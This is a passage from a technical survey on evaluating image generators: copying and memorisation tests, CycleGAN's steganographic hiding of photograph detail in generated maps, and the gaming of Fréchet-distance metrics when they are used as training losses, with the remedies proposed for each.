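where $T$, $V$ and $G$ are the discriminator's average scores for training, held-out and generated images. It is 0 when the discriminator treats held-out photographs like training ones and 1 when it treats them like fakes. Halfway along, the average held-out photograph scores midway between the two, and roughly half of them would pass as real. BigGAN's figure is what one would expect at that point, although nobody has published its scores in enough detail to check.

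How an overfitted discriminator affects the generator is less clear. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) argues that it pulls the generator towards individual training images rather than the distribution they came from. Karras and colleagues instead observed that their discriminator ended up responding to only a few features, so the generator could produce nonsense, and FID got worse. They fixed this by randomly distorting every image given to the discriminator. *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021) reports that a discriminator built on pretrained features does even better on validation images.

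Both remedies address overfitting in the discriminator, which is a separate problem from copying by the generator, so neither necessarily prevents copying. Of the three GANs that Bai, Hsieh and colleagues tested, the one with a similar kind of random distortion had the best FID, but its images were also the closest to the training images.

Brock and colleagues also tried freezing BigGAN's discriminator late in training while the generator continued to train. The generator's output collapsed immediately, and the discriminator's loss, normally between 0 and 3, rose above 300. The generator was now producing worthless images that the frozen discriminator classified as real with high confidence. Until then, only the discriminator's continued training had prevented this.

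### Tests that look for copying

The usual check for copying is to display generated images next to their nearest neighbours in the training set. This finds blatant copies if the distance measure is suitable. A copy shifted by a few pixels can be far from the original in pixel distance, and an image can combine parts of several photographs without being close to any of them. People also cannot tell by eye whether thousands of generated images are slightly closer to the training set than they should be.

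Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, addressed that last problem by adding a third group of images, real ones that played no part in training. New photographs also lie at some distance from their nearest training photograph, and a generator that doesn't copy should lie about equally far away. Take $m$ generated images and $n$ new real ones, and let $U$ be the number of pairs in which the generated image is the farther of the two from its nearest training image. Without copying, $U$ should be about half of all $mn$ pairs. The test statistic is

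$$Z = \frac{U - mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}$$

and a strongly negative value indicates copying. With 1,000 images in each group, if the generated image is farther away in 45% of pairs instead of 50%, $Z$ is about −3.9, which would happen by chance roughly once in 20,000 trials.

A generator may copy some kinds of image and draw others badly, and the two errors can cancel in the overall average. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the images into cells with k-means clustering, compute $Z$ in each cell, and average the results into a score called $C_T$.

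They first tried $C_T$ on points in the plane, with a simple generator that places a small Gaussian blob on each training point. Shrinking the blobs turns this generator into a pure copier. The Fréchet distance (computed on the points' coordinates, without Inception), precision and recall were all practically the same at the best blob size and at every smaller one. $C_T$ was near zero at the best size and fell sharply at smaller sizes.

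$C_T$ was well below zero for BigGAN's images of coffee, soap bubbles and schooners at most settings of *truncation*, which restricts the generator's random inputs to values near zero. Truncation makes images better on average but less varied. The apparent copying faded as Meehan and colleagues relaxed truncation.

Lack of variety may explain this result without any copying. A generator that draws only typical cups of coffee will produce images close to some training photograph, because typical photographs have many near neighbours. Stein and colleagues tested for this in CIFAR-10 models by computing $C_T$ with test images, which the models could not have memorised, in place of the training set. $C_T$ hardly changed, so it was mostly responding to something other than copying, which they suspect was a loss of variety. Another published score, AuthPct, failed the same control and seemed to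 follow image quality instead.

The k-means cells are another weakness. Meehan and colleagues had only 50 test images per ImageNet category, enough for three cells. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) points out that a generator could copy in regions too complex for k-means to isolate, and proposes an algorithm that is guaranteed to find copying given enough data.

*Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019) starts from a photograph and searches for the random input that makes the generator reproduce it most closely. It then compares the results for training and held-out photographs. Closer matches for the training photographs suggest overfitting, but as with the church scenes, the search can fail for reasons unrelated to overfitting.

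Gulrajani and colleagues wanted a benchmark that a generator could not win by copying its training images, and they argued that it has to use a very large sample of the generator's output. A score that needs only $m$ images can't distinguish a generator that has memorised about $m^2$ images from one with unlimited variety, by the same birthday-paradox arithmetic as in Arora and Zhang's test.

Their own benchmark trains a new critic from scratch to distinguish test photographs from about 25 million generated images. A generator that copies 50,000 training images repeats each about 500 times, so the critic can learn to recognise them. On CIFAR-10, the GAN scored 12.9 and the copied training set 14.7 (lower is better), which reverses their order under FID. In the ImageNet comparison, 1,024 memorised images were enough to win on FID, but winning on this benchmark took over a million. That number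 fell to 32,768 when each layer of the critic had a quarter as many channels, which is consistent with Arora and colleagues' theorem that fooling a larger critic takes more distinct outputs.

The benchmark has its own drawbacks, most of which Gulrajani and colleagues list. The critic resembles a GAN's discriminator, so it may favour GANs. A variational autoencoder and PixelCNN++, a model that generates images pixel by pixel, both scored worse than the copied training set, and it is hard to know how much of the difference reflects this bias rather than worse images. The critic can also overfit to the test photographs, and small differences in implementation can change the score. Because the score describes the generator as a whole, one copied image in a thousand would hardly affect it, even though that copy could harm the person in the photograph.

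### Detecting copies from diffusion models

Stein and colleagues found all the automatic scores they tried unreliable and recommended searching for copies directly. They used a calibrated pixel distance that accounts for how close an image is to the training set in general, so that plain backgrounds don't count as copies. They checked 100,000 images from each of their 41 generators. Most of the models trained on CIFAR-10 had copied some images exactly. They found no conclusive exact copies on ImageNet, faces or bedrooms, but under 0.5% of the images from DiT-XL-2, a diffusion model, closely reproduced a training photograph's content without matching it pixel for pixel. The search is laborious, needs tuning, and was not designed to find images pieced together from several photographs.

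Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) reported in *SolidMark* that the usual memorisation metrics for diffusion models have biases that depend on the dataset, and make it hard to tell whether a model has memorised a specific image. The researchers proposed a score for each image instead.

Much of the work in 2026 avoids comparing images. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) explains that searching the training set with copy-detection features is too slow while a model is generating, and describes faster methods that look for signs of memorisation inside the model. A text-to-image diffusion model typically predicts the noise in an image twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without. If the prompt triggers a memorised image, the two predictions tend to differ by an unusually large amount. Other detectors look at how the model spreads its attention over the words of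 the prompt, or at how sharply its probability density peaks.

*Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026) proved that methods based on the size of this difference work mainly at high and medium noise levels. At low noise, the direction of the difference is more informative, so the paper's detector combines the two. It beat earlier methods that don't require full generation, and was about five times faster than the previous best. It was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, which date from 2022, so the result may not carry over to current models. *Broken Memories* (2026) detects memorization by a different symptom, unusually large or small updates during sampling, and steers generation away from the memorized image only when these occur.

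These detectors avoid the search, but they detect a sign of copying rather than the copy itself, so confirming a copy still requires the training images. False alarms also matter, because a service that checks every image would block many legitimate ones even at a low error rate. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) aims to flag copies early in sampling while statistically controlling the false alarm rate, which an earlier method that monitored the whole process did not do. It also notes that prompt-based detectors can't be used on diffusion models that generate images without prompts.

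## An image translator that hides a photograph inside a map

The generators described so far were trained only to satisfy a critic. CycleGAN's generators have a second objective, and they can use differences that the discriminator misses to meet it. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN to translate images between two collections, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without data on which photograph belongs with which map.

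### Two demands that conflict

CycleGAN has two generators. $G$ turns a photograph into a map, and $F$ turns a map into a photograph. A discriminator compares $G$'s maps with real ones in overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels, and another does the same for $F$'s photographs.

The discriminators alone leave too much freedom, because $G$ could satisfy its discriminator by producing realistic maps of the wrong places. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a *cycle-consistency loss*, which requires each image to survive a round trip:

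$$\mathbb{E}\,\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $y$ is a map, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ sums the absolute differences in pixel values. This loss has ten times the weight of the discriminators' losses. When Zhu and colleagues removed it from a model that labels street scenes, a standard measure of overlap with the correct labels fell from 0.16 to 0.07.

For photographs and maps, however, the two demands conflict. Suppose two photographs $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ only in the colour of a roof, so the same map $y$ is correct for both. If $G$ outputs exactly $y$ each time, $F$ receives the same input twice and can return only one picture. By the triangle inequality,

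$$\|F(y) - x_1\|_1 + \|F(y) - x_2\|_1 \ge \|x_1 - x_2\|_1$$

so the average error is at least half the difference between the photographs. $G$ can avoid that error only by making two slightly different maps.

Slight differences in an image can store a lot of information. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 brightness values. Raising some of them by one level out of 256 and leaving the others alone can store one bit per value, or about 25 kilobytes, which is enough for a good JPEG of a photograph with the same dimensions.

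CycleGAN's maps looked fairly convincing. People who saw one next to a real map mistook it for the real one 23% of the time. A perfect fake would reach 50%, and the best competing method reached less than 3%. Zhu and colleagues also noticed that the reconstructed photographs were often close to the originals, even though photographs contain much more information than maps. They reported this as a finding about reconstruction quality and did not explain it.

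### Roof details in a blank area

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found the explanation. (Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.) They trained CycleGAN for 500 passes through about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it photographs it had not seen. One showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed that area as solid grey, yet the photograph reconstructed from that map had every dot in place.

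When Chu and colleagues amplified the local contrast of the generated maps, fine texture became visible in areas that had looked blank. They processed a real map the same way for comparison and concluded that the generated maps carried an extra signal.

To find out how the map stored the hidden signal, the researchers added random noise to the maps and measured the average change in 50 reconstructed photographs. The change was close to its maximum once the noise reached about 3 of 256 brightness levels, which is too faint to see. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together, had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint variation from pixel to pixel rather than in the visible map.

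Chu and colleagues also made two separate edits to a photograph, each adding a tree at a different place in a grass field, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. Adding both changes to the original map produced a photograph with both trees. But adding the same change to a different map did not reliably produce a tree, so the encoding of a tree depends on the rest of the image.

### Room to hide and a reason to do it

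The map discriminator was at least approximately blind to a faint, fine-grained pattern. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) suggest that the discriminator's task is hard because it is never given a real and a generated map of the same place. It has to learn what all real maps have in common, and a faint texture is easy to miss.

The discriminator may have detected the pattern to some extent, though. The amplified maps show that the pixels contained evidence that the maps were generated. Because the cycle-consistency loss has ten times the weight of the adversarial loss, training could favor a much better reconstruction even if it slightly worsened the discriminator's score. Removing the pattern and measuring the change in that score would show whether the discriminator had missed the pattern or detected it and been outweighed, but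 Chu and colleagues did not report that test.

In either case, $G$ learned to add the pattern because of the second objective, not the discriminator. The reconstruction error depends on both networks, so training adjusts $G$ to encode a signal that $F$ can decode, and adjusts $F$ to decode it. Chu and colleagues demonstrated this by searching for small changes to an arbitrary map that would make $F$ produce a chosen photograph. They found such changes for virtually any starting map, and the changes needed became smaller during training as $F$ became more sensitive to faint signals.

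*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected solutions, presents the case as collusion arising in supervised learning. "Collusion" describes the result well, but a shared loss is enough to produce it without any agreement between the networks.

The second objective can have this effect even when nothing has to be hidden. Bashkirova and colleagues trained CycleGAN to translate between two animated actors performing the same actions, so each image had one correct counterpart. Faint noise still damaged the reconstructions about six times as much as it did in a version trained to tolerate noise. Apparently, a hidden code is sometimes easier to learn than a correct translation.

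StarGAN, a photo-editing network that also trains with a cycle-consistency loss, provides another example. In *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021) used it to add glasses to a face, and the output lost the person's wrinkles and moles. When they used it to remove the glasses, the wrinkles and moles came back.

### Fine patterns that serve no purpose

Generators also leave high-frequency patterns that no part of the training objective rewards. Many build an image by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of features, which leaves regular traces. In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020), Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues found such traces in images from several GANs and attributed them to the enlarging step. In *CNN-Generated Images Are Surprisingly Easy to Spot... for Now* (2020), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier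 on generated images from only one generator, Progressive GAN, and it also recognised images from many other generators, including CycleGAN.

The "for now" in that title was prudent. *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested nine detectors on generated images that people find hard to recognise as fake, and almost all the detectors classified the images as real.

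These detectors are held-out critics, and they show that a generator's own discriminator can miss a pattern that another network detects easily. But detecting a pattern doesn't show whether it carries information that another network uses. To find that out, an investigator has to disturb the pattern and see whether that network's output gets worse, as Chu and colleagues did by adding noise.

Other researchers have found tests that need no noise:

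- Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Asymmetric GAN for Unpaired Image-to-image Translation*, gave the second network real label maps instead of generated ones. Its photographs became much worse, however similar the two kinds of map looked. Cropping a generated map from 128 to 125 pixels across also spoiled the reconstruction.
- Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented CycleGAN*, studied a version of CycleGAN that turns outline drawings into shoes and takes a random input to vary the result. From a real drawing it produced shoes of many colours. From a drawing that it had generated itself, it produced the same shoe every time, because the drawing already contained the colour.
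- Bashkirova and colleagues replaced every colour in a generated map with the nearest colour that real maps use, then measured how much the reconstruction error rose.

### Blocking the signal

The simplest fix is to corrupt the generated image during training, before passing it to the second network. Bashkirova and colleagues did this by adding Gaussian noise. With this noise in training, replacing the map's colours raised the reconstruction error on aerial photographs by 12.3, compared with 21.8 for the standard CycleGAN. The maps also became slightly more accurate.

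Noise reduces the capacity of the hidden channel without closing it. By Shannon's formula, a signal as strong as the noise can still carry half a bit per brightness value, or about 12 kilobytes in a 256-by-256 colour image. If the signal has a tenth of the noise's amplitude, the limit is about 1,400 bits. So a generator can partly compensate by writing a stronger signal, up to the point where the discriminator objects. (These are limits for an ideal code, which a network may not come close to.)

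Gao and colleagues tried several kinds of data augmentation on their face editor. Mirroring the image, changing its colours, or rotating and rescaling it did not stop the hiding. Mirroring could be expected to fail, since a mirrored image contains the same information and the second network can learn to decode it. Adding noise helped somewhat, but the faces still lacked fine detail.

A filter can target the frequencies that carry the hidden signal. In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) used CycleGAN to turn masks, which are drawn outlines of cell nuclei, into artificial microscope images for training a network that finds nuclei. One of the standard CycleGAN's images showed only one nucleus, yet CycleGAN's second network, which turns images back into masks, recovered nearly the whole mask from it. The discriminator had little basis for rejecting the image, because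 a microscope image with few nuclei can look real, just as a photograph of a church without people can.

Utz and colleagues removed the highest 50% of frequencies from each generated image before computing the cycle-consistency loss, but the discriminator still received the unfiltered image. They then trained the nucleus finder on the artificial images and tested it on real ones. The table gives its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of nuclei it finds. The strict test requires a closer match to each nucleus's outline.

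| CycleGAN version | F1, lenient test | F1, strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 74.0% | 67.4% |
| Denoising network | 74.7% | 62.4% |
| Added noise | 50.3% | 44.5% |

The results with added noise varied so much between the three training runs that their averages mean little. On a second, more uniform set of cells, where there was less hiding to begin with, the filter raised F1 by 2 points on the lenient test and 8.4 on the strict one.

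The filter improved the agreement between each image that $G$ generated and the mask that the second network recovered from it. This closer agreement let Utz and colleagues train the nucleus finder on the recovered masks. The images still differed from the original masks, so the method would not be enough for someone who needed a faithful translation of those.

### Giving the information another place to go

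With all these repairs, the cycle-consistency loss still requires details that the map cannot show. Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map, alongside red, green and blue, to store these details. The generator would then have less need to put them in the visible image.

Almahairi and colleagues built something similar. An additional network, the encoder, takes an image of a shoe and its generated outline and produces a separate code for whatever the outline lacks, such as colour. The second generator receives both the outline and the code. When the researchers added noise to the outlines, the reconstructed shoes degraded less than in the version without an encoder, which suggests that much of the information had moved into the code.

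Li and colleagues used a separate code in one direction only, from photographs to label maps. In the simpler of their two versions, the share of street-scene pixels with the correct label rose from 58.4% to 74.9%, and cropping or faint noise did much less damage to reconstructions. The extra code may not explain all of the improvement, because for half of the training cycle they filled it with random numbers, which they say also helps to break the private link between the two generators.

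An extra channel removes the translator's need to hide information in the image only if the channel is large enough to carry that information. In Li and colleagues' other version, the code has just eight numbers, probably too few to describe every roof and tree in a photograph, so the translator could still hide the remaining details in the image.

For faces, the missing details belong in the visible output, so Gao and colleagues made it easier to put them there. Their generator copies high-frequency features of the original face directly to its later layers, which leaves much less need to hide them. A second discriminator examines only the high frequencies of the result, so it can detect some of what the critic had been missing. Removing either change made the faces worse.

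They measured hidden detail by asking the editor to change nothing, twice in a row, and comparing the two outputs. The difference was 0.021 for their method and 0.059 to 0.122 with data augmentation. But RelGAN, an older editor whose faces visibly lose detail, scored 0.024, so this measure is weak evidence by itself. A more convincing test was editing a face the network had already edited. An editor that relies on hidden information tends to ignore the second request and restore the original face. Of the versions they compared, only the complete one could properly add glasses to a face it had already made smile.

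Another option is to require less exact reconstruction. Bashkirova and colleagues report better translations when the cycle-consistency loss has a lower weight for photographs than for maps. They also tried a second discriminator, which is given a photograph and its reconstruction and trained to tell them apart. This cut the error from replacing the map's colours to 7.5, lower than with noise. It isn't obvious why, since a perfect reconstruction from hidden information would pass this discriminator too. They had also reduced the weight of the cycle-consistency loss from 10 to between 1 and 2, which may explain part of the improvement. On video-game street scenes, though, a lower weight without the extra discriminator gave unreliable translations.

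*StegoGAN* (2024) treats some hiding as unavoidable when one collection contains a kind of object that the other lacks, because a faithful reconstruction needs information that the translated image should not show. The network uses the hidden information to identify these objects, separates them from the content that both collections share, and builds the translated image from the shared content alone.

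## Image generators trained directly on the Fréchet distance

CycleGAN's generators hid information in their images because a second objective rewarded it. A generator trained to minimise FID can go wrong without a second objective, because some changes lower FID without improving the images. Researchers showed this in 2022, when people mainly used FID to evaluate finished generators. In 2026, FID also became a practical training objective.

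### Seat belts and mortarboards

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) examined which parts of a generated face affect FID. It computed the feature statistics of 49,999 faces, added one more, and measured how strongly each region of the added image influenced the result. The most influential regions were mostly outside the face. Inception was trained to recognise ImageNet's thousand categories, which include seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards but not people or faces. A single linear layer turns its 2,048 features into category scores, so the features largely record which of these objects an image seems to contain.

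That suggests FID can be lowered without improving any image, by selecting generated faces so that each category turns up as often as in the real photographs. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tried this with faces from StyleGAN2. In a simple version, they matched only how often each category was Inception's top prediction. In a stronger version, they generated 250,000 faces, adjusted a weight for each by gradient descent to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 faces using the weights as probabilities. They also measured the Fréchet distance with other networks' features.

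| Features | Random faces | Top category matched | Weights optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (FID) | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 |
| ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier | 6.11 | 5.59 | 3.85 |
| SwAV, trained without category labels | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 2.76 | 2.74 | 2.64 |

Optimising the weights cut FID by 66% and the distance on CLIP features by 4%. The two distances use different scales, so only the relative changes are comparable. A further test used only a list of each image's most likely categories. As the list grew longer, FID fell steeply to just above 1.78, while the CLIP distance hardly moved.

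Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use the term *perceptual null space* for changes that alter FID without perceptibly changing the generated results. The name can mislead, because "null" describes what a human viewer perceives, not the effect on FID. When such a change lowers FID, it is a blind direction in the sense used here.

A 66% drop in FID would normally mean an obvious improvement, but the selected faces showed none. Faces with high and low weights had visible faults about equally often, so the selection had not simply thrown out the bad ones. Matching the rate of seat belts in real portraits arguably does make the generated set slightly more realistic, and the small drop in the CLIP distance fits this.

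The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator uses features from an ImageNet classifier, had about the same FID as StyleGAN2 on faces, although its faces were more often distorted and its CLIP distance was clearly worse. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for following a single training run, but not for comparing generators with very different designs or training.

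### Turning FID into a loss

The FID formula is differentiable, so in principle a generator can train on it directly, but a training step typically uses about a thousand images, far too few for a reliable FID. When Yang and colleagues trained a generator on the FID of single batches of 1,024 images, its FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84.

Their solution, *FD-loss*, computes the statistics from many images but sends gradients through only one batch. It keeps running averages of the features, $\mu$, and of the products of pairs of features, $M$, and updates them with each new batch:

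$$\mu \leftarrow \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad M \leftarrow \beta M + (1-\beta)\,M_{\text{batch}}$$

The covariance matrix is then $M - \mu\mu^\top$. With $\beta = 0.999$, most of the weight falls on the last thousand or so batches, about a million images. The method treats the contributions of earlier batches as constants, so each step takes about as much computation as training on one batch. At this stage it needs only the mean and covariance of the photographs' features, not the photographs themselves.

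Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation*, worked out which way this loss pushes each image. With a single feature, an image whose feature value is $z$ moves towards

$$m_w + \frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma}(z - m)$$

where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for generated images, and $m_w$ and $\sigma_w$ are those for real ones. Every image gets the same shift and the same stretch. For the coin that imitates a bell curve, the formula gives back $z$ itself, so the loss leaves the coin as it is.

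Yang and colleagues applied FD-loss to generators that had already finished ordinary training. Their main test case, pMF, produces an image in one step, whereas diffusion models usually take dozens. Training on Inception features lowered the FID of the largest pMF from 2.29 to 0.72, below the 1.68 of real photographs from ImageNet's validation set.

The bell curve and the coin show how generated images can score better than real photographs. By chance, the mean and variance of 100 draws from a bell curve differ slightly from 0 and 1, which gives an average Fréchet distance of about 0.015 from the exact curve. A hundred coin flips average a lower distance, about 0.010, because values of +1 and −1 nearly always have almost the right variance. The distance compares only the mean and variance, and a fresh sample of the real thing matches these only approximately.

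FD-loss did improve the images. In a study with 17 participants and 2,929 votes, people compared grids of nine images and chose the one with higher visual fidelity. For all three families of generator, they preferred the versions trained with FD-loss to the originals. They also preferred real photographs to the best of the trained generators. (The trained versions in this study used features from three networks, a variant with an FID of 0.77 for the largest pMF.)

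### Six networks instead of one

To measure what FID misses, Yang and colleagues computed Fréchet distances with six networks. Besides Inception, CLIP and DINOv2, they used ConvNeXt, a newer ImageNet classifier; MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images; and SigLIP, which learned from captions, as CLIP did. Raw distances differ by orders of magnitude between networks, so they divided each one by the distance for validation photographs:

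$$\text{FDr}_\phi = \frac{\text{FD}_\phi(\text{generated}, \text{training})}{\text{FD}_\phi(\text{validation}, \text{training})}$$

Real validation photographs therefore score 1 on every network. The generator with an FID of 0.72 averages 4.86 across the six networks, so its images are nearly five times as far from the training photographs as real ones are.

The table shows what happened when the smallest pMF trained for 50 epochs on different features.

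| Features in the loss | FID | DINOv2 ratio | CLIP ratio | Average of six ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 3.31 | 10.13 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 7.52 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.11 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 4.27 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.65 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on Inception improved all six ratios, so the lower FID reflected some real improvement. But it cut FID by three quarters and the CLIP ratio by only a tenth. Training on SigLIP more than halved the CLIP ratio but more than doubled FID. Generators trained on the newer networks produced samples with better object structure, so ranking the generators by FID would have put some of the best last.

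The average also has a weakness, because a ratio below 1 on one network can offset a high ratio on another. The largest pMF, trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE, averages 1.89, with a ratio of 0.35 on MAE and 5.77 on CLIP. A ratio of 0.35 means only that the images match the training statistics more closely than real photographs do, so it shouldn't offset a poor result on another network. The average over ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which were not used in this training, is more informative. This *held-out ratio*, used in the comparisons below, is 2.69 for the same generator.

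Yang and colleagues don't regard the six-network average as a final answer either. They believe that some visible faults escape every network they tried.

### Fréchet hacking

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, looked for changes that lower FID while making images worse. They froze the smallest pMF, added one noise pattern to every image it produced, and trained that pattern solely to lower FID. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, and the images acquired obvious fine-grained noise. This is worse than the perceptual null space, where image quality stays the same. Gao and colleagues don't explain why the noise lowers FID. Possibly the generator's images had too little of some texture that Inception responds to, and the noise supplied it.

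They also found that ordinary training can drift in a similar direction. They trained the smallest version of JiT, a multi-step generator, to produce images in one step using FD-loss with Inception features alone. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception ratio improved by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%. Gao and colleagues call this *Fréchet hacking*, meaning that the distance in the loss keeps improving while visual quality, or the distance on other features, stagnates or gets worse.

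The later rise of 8.5% is small next to the improvement FD-loss had already made. Before this training, a JiT forced to work in one step produces hardly anything recognisable. Yang and colleagues measured an FID of 292 and a CLIP ratio of 171 for the middle-sized version, and training on Inception features brought these down to 0.77 and 25.

Still, training on Inception features alone is evidently not enough to turn a multi-step generator into a good one-step generator. After 100 epochs, all three sizes of JiT had better FIDs than the multi-step originals but worse averages across the six networks. The smallest model's average was 22.5, compared with 15.7 for its original, but it fell to 5.5 when the loss used three networks.

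FD-loss produced real gains at moderate strength, but its blind directions mattered more as optimisation became stronger and longer. In a stress test, Yang and colleagues trained the smallest pMF on Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times the usual one. It reached an FID of 2.09, still better than its starting value, and an extremely high Inception score. But its images had unnatural colours and clear artefacts, and the six-network average rose from 13.7 to 50.7.

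### Adding a critic that adapts

Gao and colleagues' remedy, AdvFD, keeps SigLIP, Inception and MAE frozen in the loss and adds an adaptive critic, a fourth network that starts as a copy of Inception and continues to train. As in a GAN, training alternates between the generator and the critic. The generator reduces the Fréchet distances on all four networks, then the critic changes its features to increase the distance computed from them.

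The adaptive critic still compares only means and covariances, but it can learn features for which these differ between real and generated data. With $x$ as its feature, it can't distinguish the coin from the bell curve, because they have the same mean and variance. Training could change the feature to $\big||x|-1\big|$, whose mean differs between the two, which gives the generator an error to correct.

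A critic that can change its features can also cheat. Doubling every feature quadruples the Fréchet distance, so the fourth network could increase the distance indefinitely just by producing larger numbers. AdvFD prevents this by *whitening* the features, which means shifting and rescaling them so that real images have mean 0 and a covariance matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With one feature, the whitened distance is

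$$\frac{(m - m_w)^2 + (\sigma - \sigma_w)^2}{\sigma_w^2}$$

Doubling the feature now multiplies the numerator and denominator by four, so the distance stays the same. In practice a small constant added to the covariances keeps the division stable, so the cancellation is only approximate.

Whitening also changes how much each difference counts. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 on real images and the generator shifts its mean by 0.1, the shift adds 0.01 to the ordinary distance but 1 to the whitened one. The critic can therefore give more weight to features that barely vary in real photographs.

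Training the smallest JiT without whitening failed. FID rose to 10.69, and the held-out ratio was 40.5, compared with 8.45 for plain FD-loss. With whitening, the ratio was 6.03. The improvement over FD-loss was 29 to 41% on the three sizes of JiT but about 6% on the three sizes of pMF. JiT has to learn one-step generation almost from scratch, which may give an adaptive critic more to correct.

### Whether the adaptation is responsible

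An extra network takes extra computing time, so Gao and colleagues compared AdvFD with two controls on the smallest JiT. One kept the fourth network but froze it, and the other ran plain FD-loss for as long as AdvFD took. The third column below is calculated from their published averages over six networks and over the three held-out ones.

| Version | FID | Average ratio, networks in the loss | Held-out ratio |
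|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss | 1.00 | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| FD-loss, longer training | 1.71 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| Fourth network frozen | 1.62 | 13.3 | 8.7 |
| Fourth network adaptive (AdvFD) | 0.79 | 1.8 | 6.0 |

Only the adaptive version improved on FD-loss, so neither the extra network nor the extra time explains the gain. A generator that exploits its critics through Fréchet hacking should score better on their features and worse on others. The controls instead got worse almost entirely on the features in the loss, and their held-out ratio hardly moved. Unstable optimisation seems a likelier cause of their failure, and better-tuned controls might have come closer to AdvFD.

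The choice of adaptive critic also matters. With a randomly initialised Inception in place of the pretrained one, the held-out ratio was 7.63, and with SigLIP or MAE it was about 7.4. SigLIP and MAE were at a disadvantage, though, because Gao and colleagues trained all of Inception's weights but, to save memory, only small additions to the other two. They argue that Inception's success as an adaptive critic is consistent with its failure as a frozen one, since a network's blind directions stay fixed when it is frozen but keep changing when it adapts.

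Gao and colleagues also added other learned critics to FD-loss. A standard discriminator that judges small patches worsened the held-out ratio to 8.90. DMD, which corrects the generator with a different kind of learned critic, improved it to 6.75, although FID rose to 1.77. They describe DMD's held-out gains as limited, but those gains are 70% as large as AdvFD's. Adaptation therefore appears to help in designs other than AdvFD, though not in all of them. Raising the weight on AdvFD's adaptive term to 0.20, twice the best value, lost part of the benefit.

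### Getting more from frozen critics

BigGAN's output collapsed as soon as Brock and colleagues froze its discriminator. Training with FD-loss doesn't fail so drastically, even though its critics are frozen throughout. A frozen set of thousands of general-purpose features is evidently much harder to exploit than the output of one frozen discriminator, and two methods introduced in 2026 make it harder still.

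One approach is to compare the same features in more detail. Zhang and colleagues' method, MGFlow, describes the real features with a mixture of Gaussians, each covering part of the data. It assigns generated images to these parts in the correct proportions and matches the statistics within each part. If we split the bell curve at zero, its positive half has mean 0.80 and variance 0.36, while the coin's positive half has mean 1 and variance 0, so the coin no longer passes.

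Zhang and colleagues used the same three frozen networks as FD-loss and trained for the same 100 epochs. The table gives held-out ratios for the stronger of their two variants.

| Generator | FD-loss | AdvFD | MGFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| JiT, small | 8.45 | 6.03 | 5.70 |
| JiT, medium | 5.46 | 3.20 | 2.96 |
| JiT, large | 4.44 | 2.93 | 2.57 |
| pMF, small | 4.49 | 4.22 | 3.76 |
| pMF, medium | 2.72 | 2.57 | 2.24 |
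| pMF, large | 2.69 | 2.50 | 1.88 |

MGFlow beats AdvFD in every row without an adaptive critic. Its FIDs are higher (1.09 against AdvFD's 0.74 for the large pMF), but both are below the 1.68 of real photographs, and below that level a lower FID doesn't mean much. The frozen networks therefore captured differences that the Fréchet distance discarded. This weakens Gao and colleagues' diagnosis that fixed features are the problem.

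A finer comparison helps only with information that the features contain. With Inception as the only network in the loss, going from one Gaussian to sixteen lowered the average ratio over the other five networks from 15.0 to 13.4. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, adding SigLIP and MAE to Inception lowered the six-network average from 10.8 to 4.2. The training times differ, but the choice of networks clearly matters more than the number of Gaussians.

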